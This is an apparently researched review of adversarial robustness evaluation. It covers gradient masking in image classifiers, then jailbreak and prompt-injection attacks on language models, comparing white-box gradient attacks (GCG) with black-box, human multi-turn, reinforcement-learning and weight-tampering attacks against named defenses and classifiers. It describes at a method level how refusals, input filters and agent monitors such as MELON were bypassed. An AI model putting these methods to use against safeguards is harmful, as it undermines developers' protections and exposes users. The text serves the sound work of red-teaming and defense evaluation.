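Adversarial training can unintentionally produce gradient masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier that Kurakin and others had earlier trained against a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and takes one large step. The classifier's error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images and only 26.6% under the white-box single-step attack, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3 under that attack, so the training seemed to have worked. But when Tramèr and colleagues computed the same attack on four other models, without using the target's weights, and transferred the altered images to the target, its error rate was higher, between 35.2% and 36.3%.

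Tramèr and colleagues argued that this kind of training has two different solutions. The model can learn to resist all small changes, or it can bend its loss surface close to each image so that the gradient there doesn't help an attacker. Either way, the attacks used in training stop working. The evidence suggested that the Inception v3 trained this way had learned the second solution. Attacks computed on it were also weaker against other models. They caused an error rate of 31.1% on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

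A small change to the white-box attack fixed this. Tramèr and colleagues took a random step away from the image before computing the gradient, and the error rate on the adversarially trained model rose to 64.8%. Taking two gradient steps, which requires one more gradient computation, gave only 58.3%, because the model's gradient close to the image was a worse guide than a random direction.

This case is the most relevant to red teams that train language models against their own attackers. The training changed the signal the attacker relied on, and the attacker's falling success rate looked just like real progress. Training can also change reasoning traces, though that doesn't show that they degrade in the same way.

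To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues added attacks computed on other, fixed models to the training data, since the model being trained could not affect those models' gradients. One version of Inception v3 trained this way had an error rate of 43.3% under the white-box single-step attack and at most 33.4% under any of 20 transfer attacks, so the white-box attack again caused more errors. The model remained vulnerable to white-box attacks with a random first step or several gradient steps.

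### Seven of nine defenses

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, looked for the problem in nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine argued that their defenses withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Some used operations like rounding, which have no useful gradient. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient from run to run, or used computations so long that the gradient became extremely small or large. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two, both forms of adversarial training, performed as claimed.

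One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The paper that introduced it describes a white-box attack built for this format and reports that a model trained against the attack was 80% accurate under it on CIFAR-10. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to 67% under a transfer attack, which was a sign that the white-box attack was missing something.

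Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30% with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The attacker runs the target normally but, when computing the gradient, replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. In the brightness example, the attacker rounds the input to compute the score but ignores the rounding to compute the slope. The slope is then −1 again, so the attacker moves to 0.57 and succeeds. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy, so adding the thermometer encoding had weakened the model.

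Another broken defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers had considered an attack that accounted for many of these random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

### Attacks without gradients

In the same year, Uesato and colleagues tested some of the same defenses, partly with SPSA, an attack that doesn't use gradients. SPSA makes two copies of an image, shifting every pixel slightly in a random direction in one copy and in the opposite direction in the other, and compares the target's scores for the two. It averages many such comparisons to estimate the best direction. This requires only black-box access with output scores, but it is orders of magnitude less efficient than using real gradients.

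| Defense | Data | Accuracy under an earlier type of attack | New attack by Uesato and colleagues | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet | 15% (transfer) | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves images towards typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 75% (transfer) | SPSA | 10% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% (transfer) | White-box, averaged gradients | 1% |
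| Denoising network in front of the classifier | ImageNet | 75% (transfer) | White-box, ordinary gradients | 0% |
| Adversarial training with many-step attacks | CIFAR-10 | 47% (white-box) | SPSA | 51% |

The limit on changes was 8 out of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and 2 out of 255 for ImageNet.

In four of these rows, the earlier attack was a transfer attack from an undefended model or a simplified copy, even though the researchers had full access to the defenses they proposed. The denoising network is the clearest case. The researchers who proposed it described their test as white-box, but they had computed the attack on the classifier without the denoiser, so nobody had used the combined system's gradients, which were good.

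The last row shows the results when the white-box attack is sound. SPSA did slightly worse than the gradient attack overall, and only 0.2% of images resisted the gradient attack but not SPSA.

### A test for broken attacks

These cases led to a rule for finding bad evaluations. By the containment argument, the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better in practice, a stronger white-box attack must exist. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) included this rule in a checklist for testing defenses. It recommends trying at least one attack that uses output scores without gradients, one that uses only the predicted label, and one transferred from a similar model. It also recommends comparing the results image by image, because an average can hide individual failures. If a black-box attack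 succeeds on images where the white-box attack fails, researchers are advised to investigate what those images have in common and fix the white-box attack.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks can take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues note that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet generally finish within 100 to 1,000 iterations, while a black-box attack may need more than 100,000 queries.

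The rule can expose a broken attack but can't confirm that an attack works, because both attacks may miss the same failures, or the black-box attack may do even worse. Randomness in the target, for example, often defeats attacks that estimate gradients from queries. Athalye and colleagues had listed four other signs of masking: a single step beats many steps, random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses, a higher limit on changes doesn't help the attacker, and an attacker with no limit still fails on some images. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defense can have none of the five signs and still be unsound. It also reported that researchers had come to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound. Carlini and colleagues had warned that completely ineffective defenses could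 probably satisfy every item on their own list.

### Why AutoAttack includes an attacker with no inside access

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built the comparison into a standard tool called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them works. Three of the attacks are white-box. Two of these are improved versions of PGD with different loss functions, and the third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth attack, Square Attack, is black-box and uses only the model's output scores. It makes random changes to square patches of the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

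*Square Attack* (2019) had already found that its attack could beat white-box attacks on two adversarially trained MNIST models that many researchers had tried to break. Croce and Hein included the attack because it doesn't suffer from gradient masking and because different attacks succeed on different images. Their results for four models show how much the ranking of attacks can vary. The figures are accuracies under attack, so the lowest number in each row is for the strongest attack.

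| Model | PGD, usual loss | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack (no gradients) | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense by Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Defense by Chan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Standard adversarial training, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

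A developer who tested the defense by Pang and colleagues with only the usual white-box attack would have reported an accuracy of 89%, while an outsider with 5,000 queries per image could have reduced it to 36%. *k*-Winners-Take-All deliberately makes gradients useless by keeping only the largest values in each layer of the network, and Square Attack beat all three white-box attacks against it. Square Attack also beat them on most of the MNIST models, though usually by only a few percentage points.

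AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. PGD with the new loss was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of the four. Square Attack, which does not use white-box access, was once 70 points behind. White-box access was therefore a large advantage overall, and adding an attack without it was an easy precaution against the exceptions.

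### Was the access at fault?

In nearly all of these cases, attackers missed failures because of their attack algorithm, not their access. White-box attackers who adapted their methods broke the same defenses, and they often reduced accuracy more than black-box attackers did. Thermometer encoding was 67% accurate under a transfer attack but only 30% accurate under the adapted white-box attack. The denoising network had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attackers who had no access to it, yet its accuracy fell to zero once an attacker computed gradients through the whole system. Athalye and colleagues learned which step to replace by reading the code. A developer who gave up white-box testing because of this history would find fewer failures.

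Anyone who relied on the published figures would have been misled, whether the access or the algorithm was to blame. The testers had the weights, the code and as much time as they wanted, but they had usually invented the defenses themselves, so they had a reason to hope their attacks would fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that it is easy to assume a defense works after spending so much effort on it. Lack of time doesn't excuse the missed failures, because Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as they did attacking them.

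By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with tests against adaptive attacks, but the tests still missed failures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defenses they examined, using existing tools. Many of the original tests had reused an attack designed for a different defense. In some cases where gradients were hard to follow, a black-box attack worked, so an attacker with full access did best by not using the gradients. The thirteen are not a random sample, because the researchers chose them to illustrate different ideas, but they did so before knowing which would fail.

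Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack can still be useful, since Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test, not a substitute for studying the defense.

Image-classifier researchers now generally expect an evaluation to give the attacker full access, run a varied set of attacks that includes one without gradients, and adapt at least one attack to the defense. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists more than 120 defenses, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate from any attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack, on 1,024 images per model, and cites the 2019 checklist as the reason.

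Researchers who test language models have been slower to adopt these habits. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most tests of defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection reused fixed lists of old attacks or ran generic ones without adapting them to the defense. They judged this worse than the practice in adversarial machine learning a decade earlier.

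## Do attacks that use gradients beat other attacks on language models?

Gradient attacks on image classifiers usually succeeded once someone had adapted them to the defense, but they have been much less successful against language models. People typing into a chat window, and programs that see only a model's answers, have repeatedly broken defenses that gradient attacks rarely got past. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom had earlier used gradients to break the image defenses, wrote in October 2025 that gradient attacks on text were "still unreliable" and recommended working on the text directly.

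### Why gradients help less with text

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before processing it. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which is how the probability of the desired output would change if those numbers changed slightly. An attacker could make that slight change to an image, but in text the altered numbers usually match no token, so the attacker has to swap in a different token. The new token's embedding may be far from the original's, and the gradient is only reliable for small changes.

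Suppose for simplicity that an embedding is a single number *e*. The current token is at 0, and moving to *e* changes the log-probability of the desired output by *e* − ½*e*². The slope at 0 is 1, so the gradient points toward a larger *e*, and moving to 0.5 would raise the log-probability by 0.375. But if the only tokens in that direction are at 3 and 5, extrapolating from the gradient gives predicted gains of 3 and 5, while the actual changes are −1.5 and −7.5. An attacker who trusted the gradient would choose the token at 5, which is the worse of the two.

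Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and the effect of one word depends on the others. Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can change a model's behavior in large and unpredictable ways. An attacker can't try every text, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts of 20 tokens. Some attacks search among arbitrary embeddings and then convert the result to the nearest tokens, but the conversion can undo much of the gain.

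### GCG

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known gradient attack on text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG adds a suffix, typically nonsense, to a harmful request and tries to raise the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing. At each step, it uses gradients only to shortlist replacements for single tokens, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that does best. Errors in the gradient therefore waste time but don't directly make the attack worse. Some of the suffixes also work on models other than those used to build them.

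This takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues give the usual settings as 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 runs of the target, to produce one suffix of 20 tokens. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, measured 20 minutes per attack on an A100, a data-center chip, for models with 7 billion parameters. That is practical for a few hundred requests to a small model, but very slow for adversarial training, which constantly needs new attacks.

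GCG also optimizes for a substitute for what the attacker wants, which is an answer that begins by agreeing. A model can begin that way and then write something useless. Early tests often didn't distinguish these answers from useful ones. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock phrases, such as apologies. Mazeika and colleagues found that under this kind of scoring, changing the maximum answer length could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They trained a classifier to judge the content instead.

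### A model trained to resist GCG

HarmBench compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. At least one attack worked on each model, but none worked well on all of them. GCG did best against the most resistant models, such as Meta's Llama 2, so Mazeika and colleagues chose it as the attack to train against in R2D2, their form of adversarial training.

R2D2 saves time by keeping a pool of 180 half-finished GCG attacks. At each of 500 training steps, it improves eight of them against the current version of the model, then trains the model to refuse them. It restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s.

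GCG then succeeded in only 5.9% of test cases, compared with 31.8% for the similar-sized Llama 2 7B. The training also reduced the success of every other attack in the comparison, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG. These included PAIR and TAP, in which an attacker model writes the request in ordinary language and revises it based on the target's answer. TAP tests several versions at once and drops the weak ones. Both attacks can work using only the target's text responses.

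If Mazeika and colleagues had tested their model R2D2 only with white-box GCG, they would have concluded that it was about five times as resistant as Llama 2. They also tested it with other attacks, and suggested that adversarial training may need several kinds of attack. They saw that GCG could no longer raise the probability of an agreeing answer very far on R2D2. This could mean that few failures were left, or that GCG had become worse at finding them, as happens with gradient masking in image classifiers. Other attackers soon showed that many failures remained.

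### Random search with output probabilities

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) broke R2D2 without gradients on all 50 harmful requests they tried. The best earlier result they could find was 61%, on a different set of requests. Their program makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that raise the probability of a first word that signals agreement, much as Square Attack does with patches of an image. It needs black-box access with output probabilities, and up to 10,000 iterations per run with at most ten restarts.

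The same approach succeeded on all 50 requests for three sizes of Llama 2, for Llama 3 8B and for OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose programming interface provided some output probabilities. An answer counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score. Anthropic's interface didn't provide probabilities for its Claude models, so Andriushchenko and colleagues used other methods on them, including a feature that let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. These methods also reached 100%, although GPT-4 wrongly scored several harmless answers from Claude 2.1 as successes.

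Random search doesn't fully explain the attack's success, because it started from a handwritten template that the researchers adapted to each model. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone worked on every request. R2D2 was especially weak against a template containing an example of the forbidden behavior. The researchers had to discover this by trial and error, and GCG's search for suffixes would not have led them to it.

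Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, compared attacks under a common rule. Developers can block nonsense suffixes with a filter that rejects improbable text, and such a filter hurts GCG far more than PAIR. Boreiko and colleagues built one from a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code. It counts how often each token follows the one before it, and computes the perplexity of any stretch of *W* tokens:

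perplexity = (1/P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × 1/P(*w*₃ | *w*₂) × … × 1/P(*w*_W | *w*_W₋₁))^(1/(*W*−1))

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is. If each token follows its predecessor one time in 100, the perplexity is 100. The filter rejected an attack if the perplexity of any eight-token stretch exceeded 38,276, a limit loose enough to pass 99.9% of ordinary text. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted five attacks to the filter and ran them on ten open models.

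The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, used with their template, succeeded on 82% of requests on average, and GCG succeeded on 24%. The attacks designed to produce readable text did worse, with 19% for AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from handwritten jailbreaks, 13% for PAIR and 10% for BEAST. This is evidence that optimized attacks beat fluent ones. But GCG was the only one of the five that needed white-box access, and random search did far better. PAIR's result also depends on the model that writes its attacks, here Mixtral 8x7B, which is much weaker than current models.

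The study also shows that a poorly adapted attack can make a defense look stronger than it is. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested a similar filter and reported low attack success even on Vicuna-7B, a model with little safety training. Boreiko and colleagues write that these weak attacks created "a false sense of security". On the larger Vicuna-13B, the adapted GCG succeeded on 60% of requests and the adapted random search on 95%.

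### People who hold a conversation

GCG, PAIR and the other attacks in these comparisons put the whole attack into one message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red teamers to attack four defenses through an ordinary chat, over as many turns as they liked. They couldn't see output probabilities or internal states, but they could choose between three settings for how random the answers were. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three people could try the same request.

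Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, including two white-box ones, on three of the defenses. RR and LAT train the model's internal representations to resist harmful requests, and DERTA trains the model so that it can refuse partway through an answer. The figures are shares of the same 240 harmful requests.

| Attack | What the attacker could see | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
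| People, several turns | Text | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | Varied | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| PAIR | Text | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG | Weights and gradients | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| AutoPrompt | Weights and gradients | 1.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |

GCG was the best single automated attack on DERTA but did slightly worse than PAIR on the other two defenses. No automated attack came close to the human red teamers. The fourth defense, a commercial model called CYGNET, had resisted all automated text attacks in its developers' tests, but the red teamers broke it on 70.4% of requests. They broke CYGNET more often than RR, even though it had done better than RR against automated attacks.

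More than nine in ten of the people's successful attacks took more than one turn, which the automated attacks were not allowed. The people's advantage did not come from knowing more about the models. A white-box attacker limited to one message knows more than an outsider but can't continue the conversation, so the containment argument doesn't apply. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, since the human attack cost orders of magnitude more and the two groups worked under different limits. A successful attack took people between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. That is a lot of time for 240 requests, but a malicious user may need an answer to only one.

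### Twelve defenses against four kinds of attack

By 2025, automated attackers had improved. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published or commercial defenses, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and tried to break each with whichever methods they thought most likely to work. They considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with output probabilities, and black-box with text only. They allowed large amounts of computing power at every level because they wanted to know whether a defense worked, not how much computing power it would take to break.

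Their gradient attack was GCG. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they trained an attacker model in 32 sessions of five tries for each case. After every try, the attacker received the target's output and a score. For the jailbreak defenses, this score combined output probabilities with a judgment of the answer. For the search attack, they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, up to a limit of 800 queries. The fourth attack was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

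The table gives the highest automated result for each defense. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the underlying model for defenses that wrap around another model in tests of prompt injection against an agent. Percentages are shares of test cases, except for Data Sentinel.

| Defense | How it works | Best automated attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Search | 99% |
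| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's internal representations | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Search | 96% |
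| Protect AI | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters inputs | Search | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters inputs | Search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent with a different request and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

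Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack, GCG, on only one of the 12 defenses, RPO, so their study contains almost no direct comparison of gradients with other methods. GCG reached 96% on RPO, against 98% for reinforcement learning, which shows that it can still work well on a weak defense. The study's evidence against gradients is mostly that the researchers, who had the expertise to use them and were free to spend heavily, judged other methods more promising for the other 11 defenses.

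The target model mattered too. When the defenses protected GPT-5 Mini instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases. Nasr and colleagues thought several parallel searches would do better than the single search they ran on each case.

People again found failures that the programs missed. In the 29 scenarios that faced both human and search attacks, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. But many people worked on each scenario, and the search attack had only one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack. The participants weren't quite outsiders, because they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, though they didn't know which defense, if any, they were facing.

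One of the tests shows the value of knowing a defense's design. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarize what its tools returned, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had not been told how MELON works, and in 95% when the attacker had the paper and the implementation. An outsider could have read the paper too, but a company that keeps its design secret can give its red team this advantage over outsiders.

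### Attacks that see only text, or less

Two automated attacks published in 2026 need even less information. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a method whose only feedback from each query is whether a safety classifier flagged the input. The institute ran it against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screened inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. Human red teamers had found only one fully successful attack on the Constitutional Classifiers in over 3,700 hours.

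UK AISI graded the answers to harmful biology questions by how many specific technical details they contained. Against Anthropic's classifiers, the attack raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with some basic extra prompting. It took about 660,000 queries and cost $330. Against OpenAI's classifier, the average score reached 75.6%, for about 800,000 queries and $210. These percentages are not the share of questions on which the attack worked. A simpler jailbreak that people had found got past the main model's own refusals.

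Like Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted web connections, the method gets only one bit of information from each answer and makes up for this with an enormous number of tries. UK AISI could make that many because its accounts were exempt from bans. The method also took months to develop. UK AISI thus had about as much information as a typical outsider, but more tries and time. There is no published white-box attack on the same classifiers to compare with this one.

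*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) introduces Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) and compares it directly with GCG. IHO trains an attacker model in cycles. The attacker writes prompts, the target answers, and a judge model scores how harmful the answers are. The attacker is then trained to write more prompts like the successful ones. It never needs the target's probabilities, and it is trained to elicit a harmful answer rather than an agreeing first word.

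Each attack could sample up to 512 answers from the target per request. The figures are the share of 60 requests for which at least one answer scored 0.8 or higher out of 1. Jailbreak-R1 is another attacker model that uses reinforcement learning.

| Target | GCG, white-box | Jailbreak-R1, text only | IHO, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 68% | 85% | 88% |
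| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 13% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 10% | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 2% | 42% | 57% |

GCG, which uses gradients, was competitive with other attacks on ordinary models but almost never worked on models with added defenses. Latent and continuous adversarial training both train a model to withstand small changes to its internal numbers. This may have made gradients less useful for finding failures without removing as many failures as GCG's results suggest. IHO had trained on the 60 requests used in this test, but it did about as well on 40 others, where its success rate against circuit breakers was 72%, compared with 0% for GCG.

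IHO's developers tested attacks on models guarded by a separate detector. This put GCG at a further disadvantage because it could not compute gradients through the whole system. IHO treated the detector as part of the target and still succeeded on 35% of requests with circuit breakers and 55% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

The automated judge overstated these success rates, by 213% in the worst case, according to a check in which one researcher labeled answers by hand. With corrected rates, IHO was still well ahead of the strongest other attack in that check. The team also ran IHO against a commercial model, GLM-5.3-Flash, where it succeeded on 85% of requests within 128 tries, as scored by the automated judge. They had first considered OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they had a grant for red-teaming access.

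Outsiders can only measure how well attacks work without gradients on the most capable closed models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests, using only the text the models returned. An attempt counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, from different companies, rated the answer harmful. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play templates, succeeded in at most 0.17% of attempts on the two models tested with them.

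Reading the target's answers and adjusting to them evidently helped a great deal. TAP's low success rates offer only limited reassurance, because each search was small, with at most three rounds of refinement. Fable 5 also did better than Opus 4.8 partly because it more often returned no answer. It answered only 56% of the attempts in TAP and a one-shot persuasion attack, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew an answer, TAP's success rates on the two models were almost the same, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Anthropic could run gradient attacks on these models, but nothing in the results on open models suggests that a low GCG score would set an upper bound on the success of TAP or a patient human attacker.

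### Attacks that change the model itself

An attacker with the weights can also alter the model itself instead of searching for words to put in a prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) studies attacks that change a model's weights, for example through a little extra training, or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Gradients regain much of their usefulness here, because an attacker can change a weight by any small amount without being limited to a fixed vocabulary.

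Che and colleagues found that these tampering attacks usually did at least as well as attacks through the input, so a developer can use their success rate as a cautious estimate of what outsiders could achieve. This is the strongest evidence that privileged access can provide an upper estimate in practice. The result makes sense because if extra training can't bring out a dangerous ability, the ability may well be gone, whereas a failed search for an adversarial suffix shows only that one search found nothing.

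But such an estimate can be far too high to be useful. Che and colleagues report that tampering can easily undo even defenses designed to resist it. If tampering defeats two safeguards equally well, the result doesn't show which one outsiders would find harder to bypass with prompts. That comparison is often the important one for a company that keeps its weights secret.

Testing with privileged access can also underestimate how often outside attackers succeed. CYGNET's developers tried an attack that altered the input embeddings directly, without having to find real tokens, and it succeeded on 7.9% of requests. The red teamers working for Li and colleagues reached 70.4% by chatting with the model. The two tests may have given the model different instructions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but that seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. An attack on a model's internals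 can still fail if it searches poorly, and the pattern Che and colleagues found in the attacks they tried may not hold for all others.

### Which access gives a dependable upper estimate?

Attacks that use gradients to search for text have not had an advantage over other attacks. Against several defenses, GCG, one such gradient attack, had a success rate below 10%, while attackers who saw only text succeeded on more than half of the requests. A low GCG success rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, especially if its training involved gradient attacks or small internal changes.

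Output probabilities have been more useful than gradients, at least for single-message jailbreaks, where a first word that signals agreement is a fair sign of success. They are less informative when an agent has to carry out several actions. Nasr and colleagues found them unhelpful for scoring attempts in their search attack, and relied instead on the target's text and another model's assessment of it. Knowing the defense's design clearly helped against MELON, but such knowledge strengthens a particular attacker without showing how much stronger a different attacker could be.

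Tampering comes closest to giving an upper estimate, mainly of whether a model still has a dangerous ability. A developer can only get a lower estimate of how well outside attackers would do against a deployed product, by combining the best attacks available. That means running text-only attacks alongside the privileged ones, much as AutoAttack combines different attacks on image models. Li and colleagues did this with six automated attacks, two of them white-box, but human attackers' success rate was still 20 to 65 percentage points higher. The combination also has to include long conversations and people with time to experiment.

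## Do attacks found on one system work on another?

Outside attackers can develop an attack on a surrogate model whose weights are free to download, where they have white-box access and no risk of a ban, and then try it on the target. This transfer attack works only if the two models share the weakness it exploits.

Shared failures also make an inside attacker's results a better guide to outside attacks. If a failure occurs in many models, outsiders can find it on a surrogate model, so a developer who fixes it probably blocks an attack they would have used. But if most failures are specific to one model, outsiders have to search the target itself with few queries and may find different failures than the inside attacker did.

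### Surrogates for image classifiers

An attacker who has no suitable surrogate can train one. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier of handwritten digits and revealed only the classifier's accuracy and the labels it assigned. The attacker started with as few as 150 images, had the service label them, and trained a surrogate on the labeled images.

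In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, seeing only the labels they predicted. Using the labels from 800 queries, they trained a surrogate with logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Attacks developed on the surrogate made Amazon's classifier mislabel 96% of inputs and Google's 89%.

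Papernot and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits and tried each one's attacks on the others. A decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, mislabeled 87% of the attacks designed to fool a logistic regression model. The neural network mislabeled at most 38% of the attacks from any model. Neural networks trained on separate parts of the data mislabeled at least 49% of each other's attacks, but the attacker could change each pixel value by 0.3, ten times the common limit of 0.03.

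These attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted attacks transferred readily between large models, but that targeted attacks made with existing methods rarely produced the chosen label on a second model. Two models may roughly agree on where the "dog" category ends but disagree about which label comes next, which would explain the difference.

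Attacking several surrogate models at once helped a great deal, presumably because a change that fools several models is more likely to exploit something they share. Attacks of both kinds made this way also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service whose workings the researchers couldn't see. Most attackers of language models have targeted goals, such as making an agent send a key to a certain address, so their attacks may be harder to transfer.

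*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces transfer to the training data. Images contain patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small change can reverse. A classifier trained for accuracy learns to rely on these patterns, and another trained on a separate sample of similar images is likely to learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses the shared patterns fools both. Because models share these failures, Tramèr and colleagues were able to expose gradient masking with attacks computed on other models.

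### Suffixes from open language models

Developers train language models on overlapping text, so the models' failures might overlap too. The first prominent evidence came from GCG's nonsense suffixes. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* describes suffixes optimized for 500 steps on 25 requests at once, with white-box access to two sizes of Vicuna, an open model. Another suffix was optimized on two sizes of Guanaco as well. GCG's developers then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to closed models, whose text output was all they could see. They counted an attack as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

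| Target | Request alone | Best suffix from Vicuna | Any of several suffixes, from Vicuna and Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 66.0% |

The figures for PaLM 2 count an attack as successful if any of eight answers complied with the request. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations between users and ChatGPT, which may have made it a better surrogate for OpenAI's models than for Claude 2. Optimizing the suffix for longer sometimes reduced transfer because the suffix overfit the surrogates.

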